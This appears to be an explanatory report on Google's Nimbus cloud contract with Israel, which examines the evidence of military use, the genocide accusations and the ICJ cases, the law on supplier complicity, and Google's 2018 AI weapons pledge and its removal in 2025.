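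Nine months later the Post had much better documents about Google's work for the military, but it could not establish the link either. It described Habsora, a tool developed by the army itself that combines hundreds of algorithms to turn intercepted communications and satellite images into coordinates of possible targets. It was unclear whether Habsora or its development involved commercial cloud services.

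A cloud service can also contribute to targeting without hosting the targeting system. According to Fortune in May 2025, the Associated Press had reported that the Israeli military used Microsoft's Azure to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, which it could then check against its own AI targeting systems. Nobody has published comparable evidence about Google Cloud. Some wartime uses of commercial AI were less alarming. A senior IDF official told the Post that the military had tried several companies' technology for scanning audio, video and text in its inquiry into the failures before 7 October. The reported remarks don't include the companies' names.

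The most specific report of Israeli soldiers using a Google product concerns Google Photos, an app that stores pictures and groups those that seem to show the same person. The Intercept (2024) asked Google how the military's reported use of this feature to build a "hit list" in Gaza was consistent with Google's ban on using the app to cause serious harm. A spokesperson declined to answer and said only that Google Photos is a free product, available to everyone, which "does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs". That is accurate, but a user who already has a labelled photograph of a wanted man can use the app to find other pictures of him.

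Breese writes that the Defense Ministry used the Google Cloud tools to identify and surveil Palestinians, and cites a March 2024 New York Times report for the identifying. The Google product in that report was Google Photos, which anyone can download, so cancelling Nimbus would not have stopped soldiers from using it. The report is evidence that soldiers used Google's technology for surveillance, but not evidence about the contract that the engineer opposed.

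A former employee alleged in a whistleblower complaint that Google had helped CloudEx, an Israeli military contractor, use its AI to analyse drone footage. The allegation is mainly relevant to whether Google kept its old AI weapons pledge.

The newest evidence is about Amazon. In November 2026 the Guardian reported, based on leaked documents and military sources, that an IDF department had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud early in the war. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, the department aimed to use Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, for a facial recognition project. The army reportedly used it to look for hostages and suspected militants. The IDF declined to discuss its contracts.

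By early December 2026, reporters had published detailed accounts of Israeli surveillance data on Microsoft's cloud and on Amazon's, but none on Google's. Perhaps the military preferred to keep such data with the other two, or the people who leaked documents may not have worked on projects that used Google. The lack of such reports about Google is only weak evidence in its favour, because the upload to Amazon went unreported for nearly three years. Microsoft's experience is another reason for caution. In May 2025 it said that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, and four months later it cut off services to an Israeli military unit over surveillance.

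### Why Google sees so little

Google bills cloud customers for what they use, so it can count the hours of processing, the amount of data stored and the number of images an account sends to Cloud Vision. It doesn't normally learn what the data is about. A customer running its own program on a rented machine could be sorting tax returns or faces, and the bill could look the same. Google could learn more from its ready-made AI services, because the customer's pictures pass through its own software, but it says it doesn't look at Israel's data.

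According to a Nimbus presentation that The Intercept reviewed in 2022, customers could also download models trained with AutoML and run them on devices with no connection to the cloud. Google cannot measure how a model is used on such a device. Liz O'Sullivan, who then headed a firm that audits AI systems, gave body cameras, traffic cameras and phones as examples and warned that Google "may not even know it's happening".

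Google employees have described the same limits. One told The Intercept that the company had "no technical capacity to monitor what our customers are doing", and others told TIME that it had little ability to do so, especially with sovereign states. An Amazon spokesperson, responding to the Guardian's report about the photographs, similarly said that the company had no "visibility" into customers' workloads.

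But a provider can learn a good deal from its own business records, as Microsoft did. The employee who asked for Gemini access knew that the IDF wanted an assistant for documents and audio. Consultants who spent a year helping military units set up their part of the cloud would presumably learn which units they were and something about what each needed. Google can also ask a customer about its plans before granting extra access. So Google may know roughly what the army is trying to build even if it can't see a particular photograph or phone call.

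The EFF, an American digital rights group, argues in *Google and Amazon* (2026) that waiting for "definitive proof" of misuse in these circumstances is "willful blindness". This is a strong argument for making Google investigate, since a company is unlikely to find misuse if it doesn't look for it, but it isn't evidence of what the army did. When The Intercept asked in 2025 how much Google could see of Israel's use of its services, a spokesperson sent back a statement from the year before, which ended, "Nothing has changed."

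## On what grounds are Israeli forces accused of genocide, and what would that mean for a supplier?

A UN inquiry and several human rights organisations have concluded, as the engineer did in his flyer, that Israeli forces were committing genocide in Gaza. Israel and its closest allies reject the charge, and no international court has ruled on it. Even if a court agreed with him, the duty to prevent genocide would not apply to Google, because it binds governments, not companies.

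### What counts as genocide

The 1948 Genocide Convention lists five acts: killing members of a group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, imposing measures to prevent births, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. Any of these is genocide if the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, "as such". "As such" means that the perpetrator must target the victims because they belong to the group.

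The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and, as the legal scholar Craig Martin (2026) points out in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, doesn't require any killing. But it is narrow about intent. An army that flattens a district to kill the fighters in it, without caring about the families who live there, may be committing war crimes. The same destruction is genocide only if the army also means to destroy the group those families belong to.

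Governments rarely write down such an aim, so judges usually have to infer it from what soldiers did and what leaders said. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states, set a strict test in *Bosnia v. Serbia* in 2007. The evidence must be "fully conclusive", and a pattern of conduct proves genocidal intent only if no other inference is reasonable. The Court applied that test and found genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys in 1995, but nowhere else in the Bosnian war. It found no genocide in a later case between Croatia and Serbia. According to Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), this approach is "structurally designed" to make findings of genocide rare.

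### Who has accused Israel, and on what evidence

The most authoritative finding against Israel comes from a UN Human Rights Council Commission of Inquiry headed by Navi Pillay, a former UN human rights chief. On 16 September 2025, after two years of investigation, it concluded that Israeli authorities and forces had committed four of the five acts, all except the transfer of children (United Nations, 2025). The New Arab's *UN experts confirms what Palestinians have long said* (2025) lists some of the Commission's evidence: the scale of the killing, the blocking of aid, forced displacement and the destruction of a fertility clinic. The Commission treated the attack on the clinic, which destroyed thousands of embryos, as a measure to prevent births. It also concluded that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and other leaders had incited genocide.

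The Commission concluded that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference from Israeli leaders' statements and the conduct of the war as a whole. The ICJ uses the same test for intent, but such commissions generally decide facts on "reasonable grounds", a lower standard of proof than the Court's. The three commissioners also heard no defence from Israel, which refused to cooperate. Their 72-page analysis is a serious legal finding by experienced people, but it is not a verdict and doesn't bind any court.

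Amnesty International concluded in December 2024 that Israel was committing genocide. That month, Human Rights Watch found that Israel had deliberately deprived people in Gaza of water, and called this the crime against humanity of extermination and an act of genocide. But it said only that the pattern of conduct and officials' statements "may indicate" genocidal intent. In July 2025 two Israeli organisations, B'Tselem and Physicians for Human Rights Israel, also concluded that Israel was committing genocide.

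The Commission published its report in the same month that the engineer probably stopped working, so he is unlikely to have relied on it for the flyer. Amnesty's report was available to him, and perhaps the two Israeli ones were too. He was repeating a conclusion that established organisations had published.

### The case at the International Court of Justice

South Africa sued Israel at the ICJ in December 2023. On 26 January 2024 the Court ordered Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts in Gaza, to prevent and punish incitement, and to let in humanitarian aid. Even Aharon Barak, the judge Israel appointed to the case, voted for the orders on incitement and aid. The Court issued more orders in March and May.

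These orders are provisional measures, which the Southern Africa Litigation Centre's *Long wait for decision in SA's genocide case at ICJ* compares to temporary injunctions. A court issues them quickly, before it has tested the evidence, to prevent irreparable harm while it considers the case. The judges found it plausible that at least some of the rights South Africa claimed for Palestinians came under the Convention. The orders bind Israel and rest on a finding of urgent risk to those rights. People often wrongly cite the orders as a finding that genocide occurred or was plausible. Joan Donoghue, who presided over the Court in January 2024, later told the BBC that it had not decided whether the claim of genocide was plausible.

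In May 2024 the Court told Israel to halt its offensive in Rafah, in southern Gaza, but the judges disagreed about what the order meant. According to Nowosenetz, a blogger for The Times of Israel, four judges read it as still allowing defensive operations against Hamas, and Israel read it the same way and carried on. Frykberg (2026) reports in *Gaza genocide* that South Africa made a further submission in September 2026 about Israel's failure to comply with the Court's orders.

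A judgment is years away. South Africa filed its full written case in October 2024. Israel twice asked for more time and filed its response on 12 March 2026, according to the Presidency of South Africa's *South Africa notes Israel's response filing to the ICJ* (2026). South Africa then asked for a second round of written arguments, partly because Israel disputes the Court's power to hear the case. Israel called the extra round unnecessary, according to JNS's *International Court of Justice extends timeline in South Africa's genocide case against Israel*. The Court agreed to the extra round and gave South Africa until 22 November 2027 and Israel until 22 May 2029. As of early December 2026, it had not scheduled hearings on whether Israel committed genocide.

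### What the Myanmar ruling changed

On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice held a state responsible for committing genocide for the first time. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the judges found by nine votes to six that Myanmar's army had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in 2017.

The Court kept its strict test for genocidal intent but clarified it, as the international lawyer Marko Milanovic explains in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Genocidal intent must be the only reasonable explanation for the conduct, but it need not be the army's only intent. Soldiers can fight a real enemy while also trying to destroy part of a people, so proof that Israel was fighting Hamas wouldn't defeat the charge. But South Africa would still have to show that the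 war against Hamas, however brutal, can't reasonably explain what happened without an intent to destroy Palestinians as a group.

In *What the ICJ's ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (Justice in Conflict, 2026), Mark Kersten goes further and expects the Court to treat arguments such as "it's a war of self-defence, not genocide" as legally irrelevant. This seems too strong, because although self-defence can't justify genocide, a military purpose is still evidence about why soldiers acted as they did. Milanovic notes in the second part of his EJIL: Talk! analysis that most of the Rohingya victims were already in the army's power, whereas most deaths in Gaza resulted from the fighting. A military reason is much harder to find for killing captives than for bombing a street that might contain fighters.

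The acts the Court found also differ from those at issue in Gaza. Kersten lists them as killing, serious harm and preventing births. His list does not include destructive living conditions, the category that covers cutting off food and water and is central to the accusations against Israel.

Lawyers on both sides still expect the ruling to help South Africa. In *Israel should be concerned by the ICJ's genocide ruling on Myanmar* (Chabin, 2026), Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University, says Israel's lawyers "have reason to be apprehensive" because the judges now weigh the whole record instead of looking for particular patterns. Mann (2026), in *After Myanmar*, agrees that the legal case against Israel is now considerably stronger, but thinks political pressure may make the Court more cautious when it rules on Israel.

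### Israel's answer and those who share it

Israel calls the charge baseless. Its Foreign Ministry described South Africa's case as "a propaganda campaign" in the service of Hamas, according to The Jerusalem Post, and dismissed the Commission's report as distorted and false. Israel's written defence is not public, but it has made its main arguments publicly. It says it is fighting Hamas, which led the attacks of 7 October 2023 that killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages, and that Hamas fights from among civilians. It also points to its warnings before attacks, its evacuation orders, the humanitarian zones it set up and the vaccination of Palestinian children.

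The precautions are Israel's best evidence on intent, since an army that meant to destroy a people would have little reason to vaccinate that people's children. But how much they prove depends on what else the army did, and the Commission found that Israeli forces had also attacked people in areas designated as safe. The Myanmar judges held that a state can have genocidal intent even if it did "not take every opportunity it had" to destroy the group. Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry has counted more than 74,000 dead, without separating fighters from civilians, but the death toll alone does not settle the question either way.

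The United States has called South Africa's case meritless. Before the Myanmar ruling, its ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, warned the Court not to "lower the legal threshold for proving genocide", according to The Jerusalem Post's *ICJ Myanmar genocide ruling could impact Israel's Gaza case*. He feared that others would use a weaker standard against American and allied soldiers. Germany said in January 2024 that the accusation had no basis whatsoever. Britain, where the engineer worked, was more cautious. Its foreign secretary, David Lammy, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair in September 2025 that the government had not concluded that Israel was acting with genocidal intent. He did not deny that Israel's conduct might break other rules of war.

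Some scholars also reject the charge, including the historians Norman Goda and Jeffrey Herf, who argued in The Washington Post in 2024 that it is wrong to call Israel's war against Hamas a genocide. Cohen and Shany (2026) raise a legal objection instead, arguing in *Gambia v. Myanmar* that the ICJ's new approach makes it hard to tell genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. This is a reason to use the word "genocide" carefully, but it should not reassure a supplier, because no company should assist ethnic cleansing or crimes against humanity either.

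### Who has a duty to prevent genocide

In *Bosnia v. Serbia* the Court decided that Serbia had neither committed the Srebrenica genocide nor been an accomplice to it, but had failed to prevent it. Serbia had close political, military and financial ties to the Bosnian Serb forces and did not use those ties to try to stop the genocide.

The judges said that a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but that it need not succeed. A state with more influence over the perpetrators must do more. The duty begins when the state learns of a serious risk of genocide, or should have learned of it, so a government can't wait for proof.

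In 2007 the Court added that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually takes place. *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide* (Pavlopoulos, 2026) says the Court has now changed its position, so a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide, even if none occurs. Milanovic identifies the duty to prevent as the one clear break with the Court's earlier rulings. Governments that supply Israel therefore have more reason to worry about the January 2024 order, whatever the Court eventually decides about Gaza. Nicaragua has already brought such a case against Germany, accusing it of "facilitating genocide" through its support for Israel, and in September 2026 Germany asked the judges to throw the case out for lack of jurisdiction, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026).

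The Convention's duty to prevent genocide binds the countries that signed it. Google almost certainly knew of the Court's orders, but the duty would apply to the company only if a government passed it on, for example by banning certain exports or services. Neither Britain nor the United States is known to have done so for Nimbus.

British judges have also been unwilling to enforce such duties against their own government. In June 2025 the High Court in London rejected a challenge by the Palestinian group Al-Haq to Britain's continued supply of parts for F-35 fighter jets that Israel might use. The court held that ministers and Parliament should decide such a political question.

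### When a supplier becomes an accomplice

The Genocide Convention requires states to punish complicity in genocide, including by private individuals. In England and Wales, the International Criminal Court Act 2001 makes it a crime to commit genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, or to help someone else commit them. It covers help given in England for a crime that foreigners commit abroad, so in principle it could cover work done in a London office. Only the Attorney General can authorise a prosecution.

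Proving what a supplier knew would be difficult. Under English law an accomplice must generally intend to help and must know the facts that make the other person's act a crime. For genocide, those facts include the perpetrator's intent. Knowledge of that intent also mattered in the case of Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman who sold Saddam Hussein's government chemicals for making mustard gas. In 2005 a court in The Hague found that Iraq had committed genocide against the Kurds, and convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes because he knew what the chemicals were for. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution had not proved that he knew of the genocidal intent.

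Van Anraat sold the raw material for a weapon, while Google sells general-purpose computing, and no published evidence connects its cloud to a particular attack. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone at Google knew of specific crimes and knowingly helped with them. Commission reports and court orders make it harder for executives to say that they had no warning, but don't by themselves show that the executives knew the accusations were true.

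An employee's criminal liability also depends on rank. In 1946 a British military court tried three men from the firm that had supplied Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz. It sentenced the owner and his deputy to death but acquitted the firm's gassing technician, who had no say over the sales. A DeepMind researcher who has no part in the Nimbus contract is even further removed. For nearly all staff, the complicity implied by the flyer's question about whether their pay was worth it was therefore moral rather than criminal.

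A war crimes charge would be easier to bring than a genocide charge, because it doesn't require an intent to destroy a group. In November 2024, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister for alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity, not genocide. The court can try only individuals, not companies.

The standard that best fits a cloud provider is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They ask companies to look for harm that they might cause, contribute to or be linked to through their customers. A company that finds such a link should use its influence to reduce the harm and, if it has too little influence, consider ending the relationship. Google says it is committed to these principles, and its advisers used similar language in their warnings before it signed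 the Nimbus contract. But the principles are not law, so nobody can sue Google merely for falling short of them. The contract also apparently stops Google from restricting the customer, which leaves it little influence.

### The Special Rapporteur's report and Sergey Brin's reply

Francesca Albanese, the UN Special Rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, applied these ideas to named companies in a summer 2025 report. A special rapporteur is an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council and doesn't speak for the UN as a whole. According to her report, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave Israel "virtually government-wide access" to cloud and AI technology. She wrote that Microsoft and the Nimbus suppliers provided critical infrastructure when the army's own cloud became overloaded in October 2023.

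According to Computer Weekly's summary, Albanese argued that Alphabet and the others would have pulled out "long ago" if they had done proper human rights checks. She called on companies to stop such work and on courts to investigate executives. But her account of Google relies largely on earlier journalism and does not trace any particular attack to the company's services. She makes a stronger case that Google ignored the Guiding Principles than that it took part in a crime.

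Israel called the report legally groundless and defamatory. The United States imposed sanctions on Albanese in July 2025, partly over letters she sent to American companies.

The reply closest to the engineer's workplace came from Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who sits on Alphabet's board and works on Gemini. According to The Washington Post, Brin joined DeepMind staff discussing the report on an internal forum that July. He wrote that using the word "genocide" about Gaza was "deeply offensive to many Jewish people who have suffered actual genocides". He also advised care in citing "transparently antisemitic organizations like the UN". A spokesperson for Brin later said he was responding to a discussion that cited a plainly biased and misleading report.

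Brin was giving a personal opinion, not announcing a policy, and he didn't answer Albanese's points about the contract. But he posted it on a forum for the engineer's colleagues, two or three months before the engineer lost his job. If Google allowed this post while it deleted others for containing the same word, as Liguori alleges, the engineer could argue that the company tolerated one side of the argument more than the other. There is no public evidence that Brin knew of the engineer or was involved in his departure.

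### How far the engineer's claim goes beyond settled law

If he is claiming that Google itself had a duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide, that goes well beyond settled law. The Myanmar ruling doesn't support this claim, because it widened states' duties but didn't extend them to companies.

His lawyers may be making a narrower argument. His claim form is not public, and Computer Weekly's phrase, "legal obligations around the prevention of genocide", could include the duty not to be an accomplice, which does apply to private people in England under the 2001 Act. That argument would have a firmer legal basis but would need more facts about what Google's managers knew of the army's use of their products. He could also have said that Google was risking complicity in war crimes. He would then not have to argue about genocidal intent, and the claim would match the belief he relies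 on in the tribunal.

The tribunal won't decide whether Israel committed genocide, and the claimant may not have to show that Google broke the law, because UK whistleblowing law can protect a worker who reasonably believed that it did. He can cite a good deal of support for his belief about what is happening in Gaza, but that doesn't by itself make it reasonable to believe that Google had a legal obligation to act on it.

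## What did Google pledge in 2018, and what did it remove in 2025?

The engineer's other grievance is that in February 2025 Google deleted a promise about weapons and surveillance that it had published in June 2018. The promise was narrower than many reports of its removal suggested. It was also voluntary, so it isn't obvious what the engineer and his colleagues lost with its deletion.

### How Project Maven led to the pledge

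Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI, some of it supplied by Google, to analyse footage from surveillance drones. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this analysis was part of the military's process for choosing targets. Staff who objected feared the project was a first step towards AI that kills, according to the BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons*.

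In April 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's work on Project Maven, according to CNN (2025). They demanded a policy that neither Google nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology". CNN counts about a dozen resignations, whereas Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported dozens at the time. According to the Arms Control Association, a Google executive reportedly told employees on 1 June that the company would not seek to extend its work on Maven. Pichai published the AI Principles on 7 June.

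The staff had asked Google to stay out of warfare technology altogether, but Google promised less. Pichai's post doesn't mention Maven, and the new rules would not clearly have forbidden it. Software that labels objects in drone footage doesn't injure anyone by itself. Whether it "directly" facilitates injury, in the words of the pledge, depends on how much happens between the labeling and a missile strike.

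### What the pledge covered

The pledge was one section of the principles, headed "AI applications we will not pursue". It came after seven general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and building in privacy. Google promised not to "design or deploy" AI in four areas:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause "overall harm";
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
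- tools for collecting or using information in surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- anything whose purpose conflicts with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The clause on overall harm was barely an exclusion. Google could still go ahead despite a material risk of harm if it added suitable safety constraints and judged for itself that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

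The weapons clause was firmer, but much depended on the word "principal". The clause would plainly rule out guidance software for a missile, but not an image-recognition service that shops use to sort photographs, even if an army bought it too. The words "or implementation" arguably widen the clause. If Google set up the same service for an army mainly to find targets, injury might be the principal purpose of that installation, though not of the product. Pichai's post doesn't define "principal" or "implementation".

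In its 2018 pledge, Google ruled out only surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and it didn't list the norms. People often leave out this limit when they describe the clause. The headline of Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) suggests a ban on all surveillance. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* describes a ban on AI whose primary purpose is surveillance, but a wiretap approved by a judge could satisfy the clause even though surveillance is its whole purpose. The Office of Senator Markey's *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions* (2025) has a more accurate paraphrase, "certain surveillance technologies". Anyone who accuses Google of breaking the pledge would have to identify a norm and show that a customer violated it, not just that the customer used Google's AI to watch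 people.

Pichai wrote that Google was not developing AI for use in weapons but would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. He said Google would seek more such work. A contract with an army, Israel's or any other, therefore didn't break the pledge by itself.

He called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". In the next paragraph he promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". The version of Google's *AI Principles* that was online in 2024 had a plainer warning directly beneath the four exclusions, "this list may evolve". People sometimes date that warning to 2018, but it does not appear in his post from that year. An employee who read the 2024 page to the end was warned that the exclusions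 could change, but might reasonably have expected Google to amend the list rather than drop it.

### What Google deleted, kept and added

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the seven aims and four exclusions with three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The table compares the old wording with Google's *AI Principles* as they stood in May 2025.

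| Subject | Old text | New text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people | No mention | Deleted |
| Surveillance | No AI for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No mention, though Google promises to promote "privacy and security" | Deleted |
| International law and human rights | No technologies whose purpose contravenes their widely accepted principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" those principles, and with "user goals" and "social responsibility" | Weakened |
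| Benefits against risks | No technologies likely to cause overall harm; where there is a material risk, benefits must substantially outweigh it | Google develops applications where likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" | Test kept, but no longer under a list of exclusions |
| Harmful uses by others | Google "will work to limit potentially harmful or abusive applications", and lists factors to consider | Testing, monitoring and safeguards to reduce "unintended or harmful outcomes" | Weakened; factors deleted |
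| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" | Weakened |
| Speed and growth | No separate aim | "Bold innovation", including "rapid iteration" and AI that drives economic progress | Added |
| Intellectual property | No mention | Google respects intellectual property rights | Added |

Google kept a reference to human rights, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new wording "almost meaningless". This is harsh but has some basis. Google replaced a clause describing technologies it would refuse to build with one that describes internal procedures and lists human rights alongside the user's goals without ranking them. If the user is an army that wants to do something unlawful, Google's staff can't tell from the new clause which should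 prevail.

Google used firmer language in *Responsible AI*, the blog post that announced the change, saying that its AI research and applications would "stay consistent with" the same principles of international law and human rights. As worded, this is broader than the old clause, which covered only technologies whose purpose was unlawful. But the sentence is in a blog post, not in the policy, and it doesn't name any application that Google would turn down.

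Google removed the four exclusions without explicitly permitting what they had ruled out, and the new principles don't mention armies or national security. The blog post explains at some length why Google was updating its principles, but it doesn't mention the removal or use the words "weapons" or "surveillance". Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, reported the deletion after viewing screenshots of the old page. When they asked Google to comment, a spokesperson sent them the blog post.

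Google does not seem to have changed the text since. Its *Progress Report*, published in February 2026, said that the principles it had "updated last year" continued to guide its work. Nobody has reported that Google has revised them again or restored the pledge.

### The reasons Google gave

James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, wrote the post announcing the change. Hassabis became DeepMind's chairman in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). The engineer worked at DeepMind and petitioned against the change with several hundred colleagues.

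Manyika and Hassabis began by saying that AI had been a niche research topic in 2018, whereas billions of people now used it and countless organisations built on it. This is a fair reason to revise the weapons clause. A model like Gemini can write emails or summarise intelligence reports, so it has no clear principal purpose, and a test based on one can't do much to limit it. But Google had already acknowledged in its 2018 principles that "many technologies have multiple uses". It told staff to consider how easily someone could adapt a tool to a harmful use, and whether Google was supplying a general tool or building a custom one. As AI spreads, Google has to make such judgements more often, which is a reason to write better guidance. Manyika and Hassabis kept a little of the 2018 guidance, saying that Google would consider whether a project needed bespoke research or relied on widely available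 technology.

They also pointed to shared frameworks for developing AI safely, which the G7 group of rich democracies, the International Organization for Standardization and several governments had published. Google now based its progress report on an American one. These frameworks may be better than a company's own rules for testing a chatbot or protecting data, but they don't replace a ban on weapons, because they mostly set out how to manage risk and leave companies to decide what to build. Binding law doesn't replace one either. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that the European Union's AI Act restricts facial recognition in public places but leaves out military uses entirely.

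Hassabis soon sounded less confident about common rules. At a summit in Paris the following week, he told Axios in *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that rules to control AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder. He also warned that AI becomes harder to keep safe as the race to develop it intensifies. He may well have believed this when he signed the post, since someone who expects no treaty has more reason to want democracies to win. But his remarks undercut the suggestion that international standards had made Google's own limits less necessary.

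The remaining reason, geopolitics, is the most substantial. Manyika and Hassabis wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". Hassabis was blunter that spring in TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. He said that "the world's become a much more dangerous place" and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted.

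Many people who dislike the deletions could accept part of this argument. Democracies do get attacked, and according to the BBC, British MPs had argued that January that the war in Ukraine showed AI's "serious military advantage on the battlefield". If the best AI companies refuse all weapons work, their own governments will buy from worse ones. But the argument supports deleting only the weapons ban. A democracy doesn't need Google's help with surveillance that violates international norms, or with technology whose purpose contravenes human rights, so Google could have kept those two clauses. It could also have lifted the weapons ban for democracies alone, but the new principles don't limit who the customer may be. Google would have lost nothing by keeping the other two clauses if, as it might argue, its continuing promise to respect international law made them redundant.

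The post did not mention business or domestic politics. OpenAI had dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024 (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*), so Google was giving up work that a rival could now take. Fortune noted that Google's change came weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, speculated that the company feared the new administration would treat it badly if it wouldn't make weapons, though he said he had no inside information. These motives are plausible, but no internal document proving them has been made public.

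### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

In the same TIME interview, Hassabis denied that Google had given anything up, saying "Nothing's changed about our principles." He added that Google had always had to weigh benefits against harms, that the benefits had to be substantially greater, and that international law and human rights were "all still in there".

Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who resigned in June 2026, quotes this answer in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) and objects that Hassabis can't have removed the prohibitions and also changed nothing. Turner also argues that a rule of weighing benefits against harms isn't a principle, because a principle is a commitment you make in advance "so that you can't talk yourself out of it later".

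Hassabis is right that the 2018 principles included a weighing test and that the current ones still refer to human rights. But the 2018 principles also listed things that Google would not do, and Google removed that list in 2025. Someone who worked at Google because of the list would have good reason to think that the principles had changed.

Hassabis has a case against such lists. In a passage from a biography that Turner reproduces, he said that drawing bright lines years in advance was unrealistic because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". The weapons clause is some evidence for this, since Google wrote it with single-purpose products in mind and it fits general-purpose models badly. However, a company can redraw a line that it put in the wrong place. Turner objects to a company deciding each case as it arises, usually in private and with a large contract on offer.

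### What the critics got right

Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) called the change a dangerous precedent. Amnesty researcher Matt Mahmoudi said it would let Google sell products for mass surveillance, for software that generates targets, and for drones that carry out "signature strikes", which are attacks on people chosen for their patterns of behaviour. These were predictions, and no published evidence shows Google selling a product built for any of these uses.

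Human Rights Watch's headline also went beyond the evidence, because Google had not announced that it was willing to develop AI for weapons. The organisation inferred this from the missing ban and the new talk of national security. The inference was reasonable, and Google's later dealings with the Pentagon have strengthened it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights made a more modest request, asking Google to justify the change and explain in detail which safeguards would keep its military work within the laws of war. The new principles contain neither the justification nor the explanation. The laws of war require armies to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive civilian harm, and the Center doubted that current AI models were reliable enough to help them do either.

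Both human rights organisations also argued that voluntary promises can't replace law. Amnesty called for binding rules in place of a "facade of self-regulation", and Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch told the BBC that Google's "unilateral" decision showed why such rules were needed. There is some tension in this position, because if the pledge was only a facade, removing it did little damage. Human Rights Watch admitted that it was unclear how far Google had followed the old principles, but said workers had been able to cite them when objecting to a project.

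### Did the pledge ever bind Google?

The pledge was probably not legally binding. Google made it to the world at large, without a contract or an outside body that could enforce it, and kept the power to rewrite it. In practice, it did constrain Google somewhat, at least at first. In October 2018 Google dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion and said, as CNN reports, that "we couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles". Google also said at the time that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might have lost anyway. Still, Google would have had little reason to cite the principles to its largest potential defence customer if it didn't take them seriously.

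The pressure on Google to keep its pledge came from employees. Thousands of them had just opposed Maven, and the published list gave them a standard to cite in the next dispute. That pressure weakened over the following years. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google learned from the episode to restrict internal communication, and that it closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Layoffs across the industry also made workers easier to ignore. By 2025, Google could expect to withstand the anger over removing the pledge, and it did.

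Putting a promise in a contract might not have helped much. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis insisted on a clause that barred military use of DeepMind's technology. TIME reports that this protection "quietly disappeared" over several corporate restructurings. DeepMind's founders had the best reason to enforce the clause, but by then they were Google executives. A contract with an independent party, such as a charity or a public body, might have lasted longer.

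Google's rewrite did not change a separate public pledge that DeepMind and its founders signed in 2018. They promised not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. This pledge covers far fewer weapons than Google's old clause. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner argues that Google's latest military contract appears to break the pledge. That depends on whether selling a general-purpose model to an army that may use it in such weapons counts as "support". Turner concludes that society should rely on binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

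### The Pentagon contracts that followed

Five months after Google deleted the pledge, the Pentagon's AI office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). Documents that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit show that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting".

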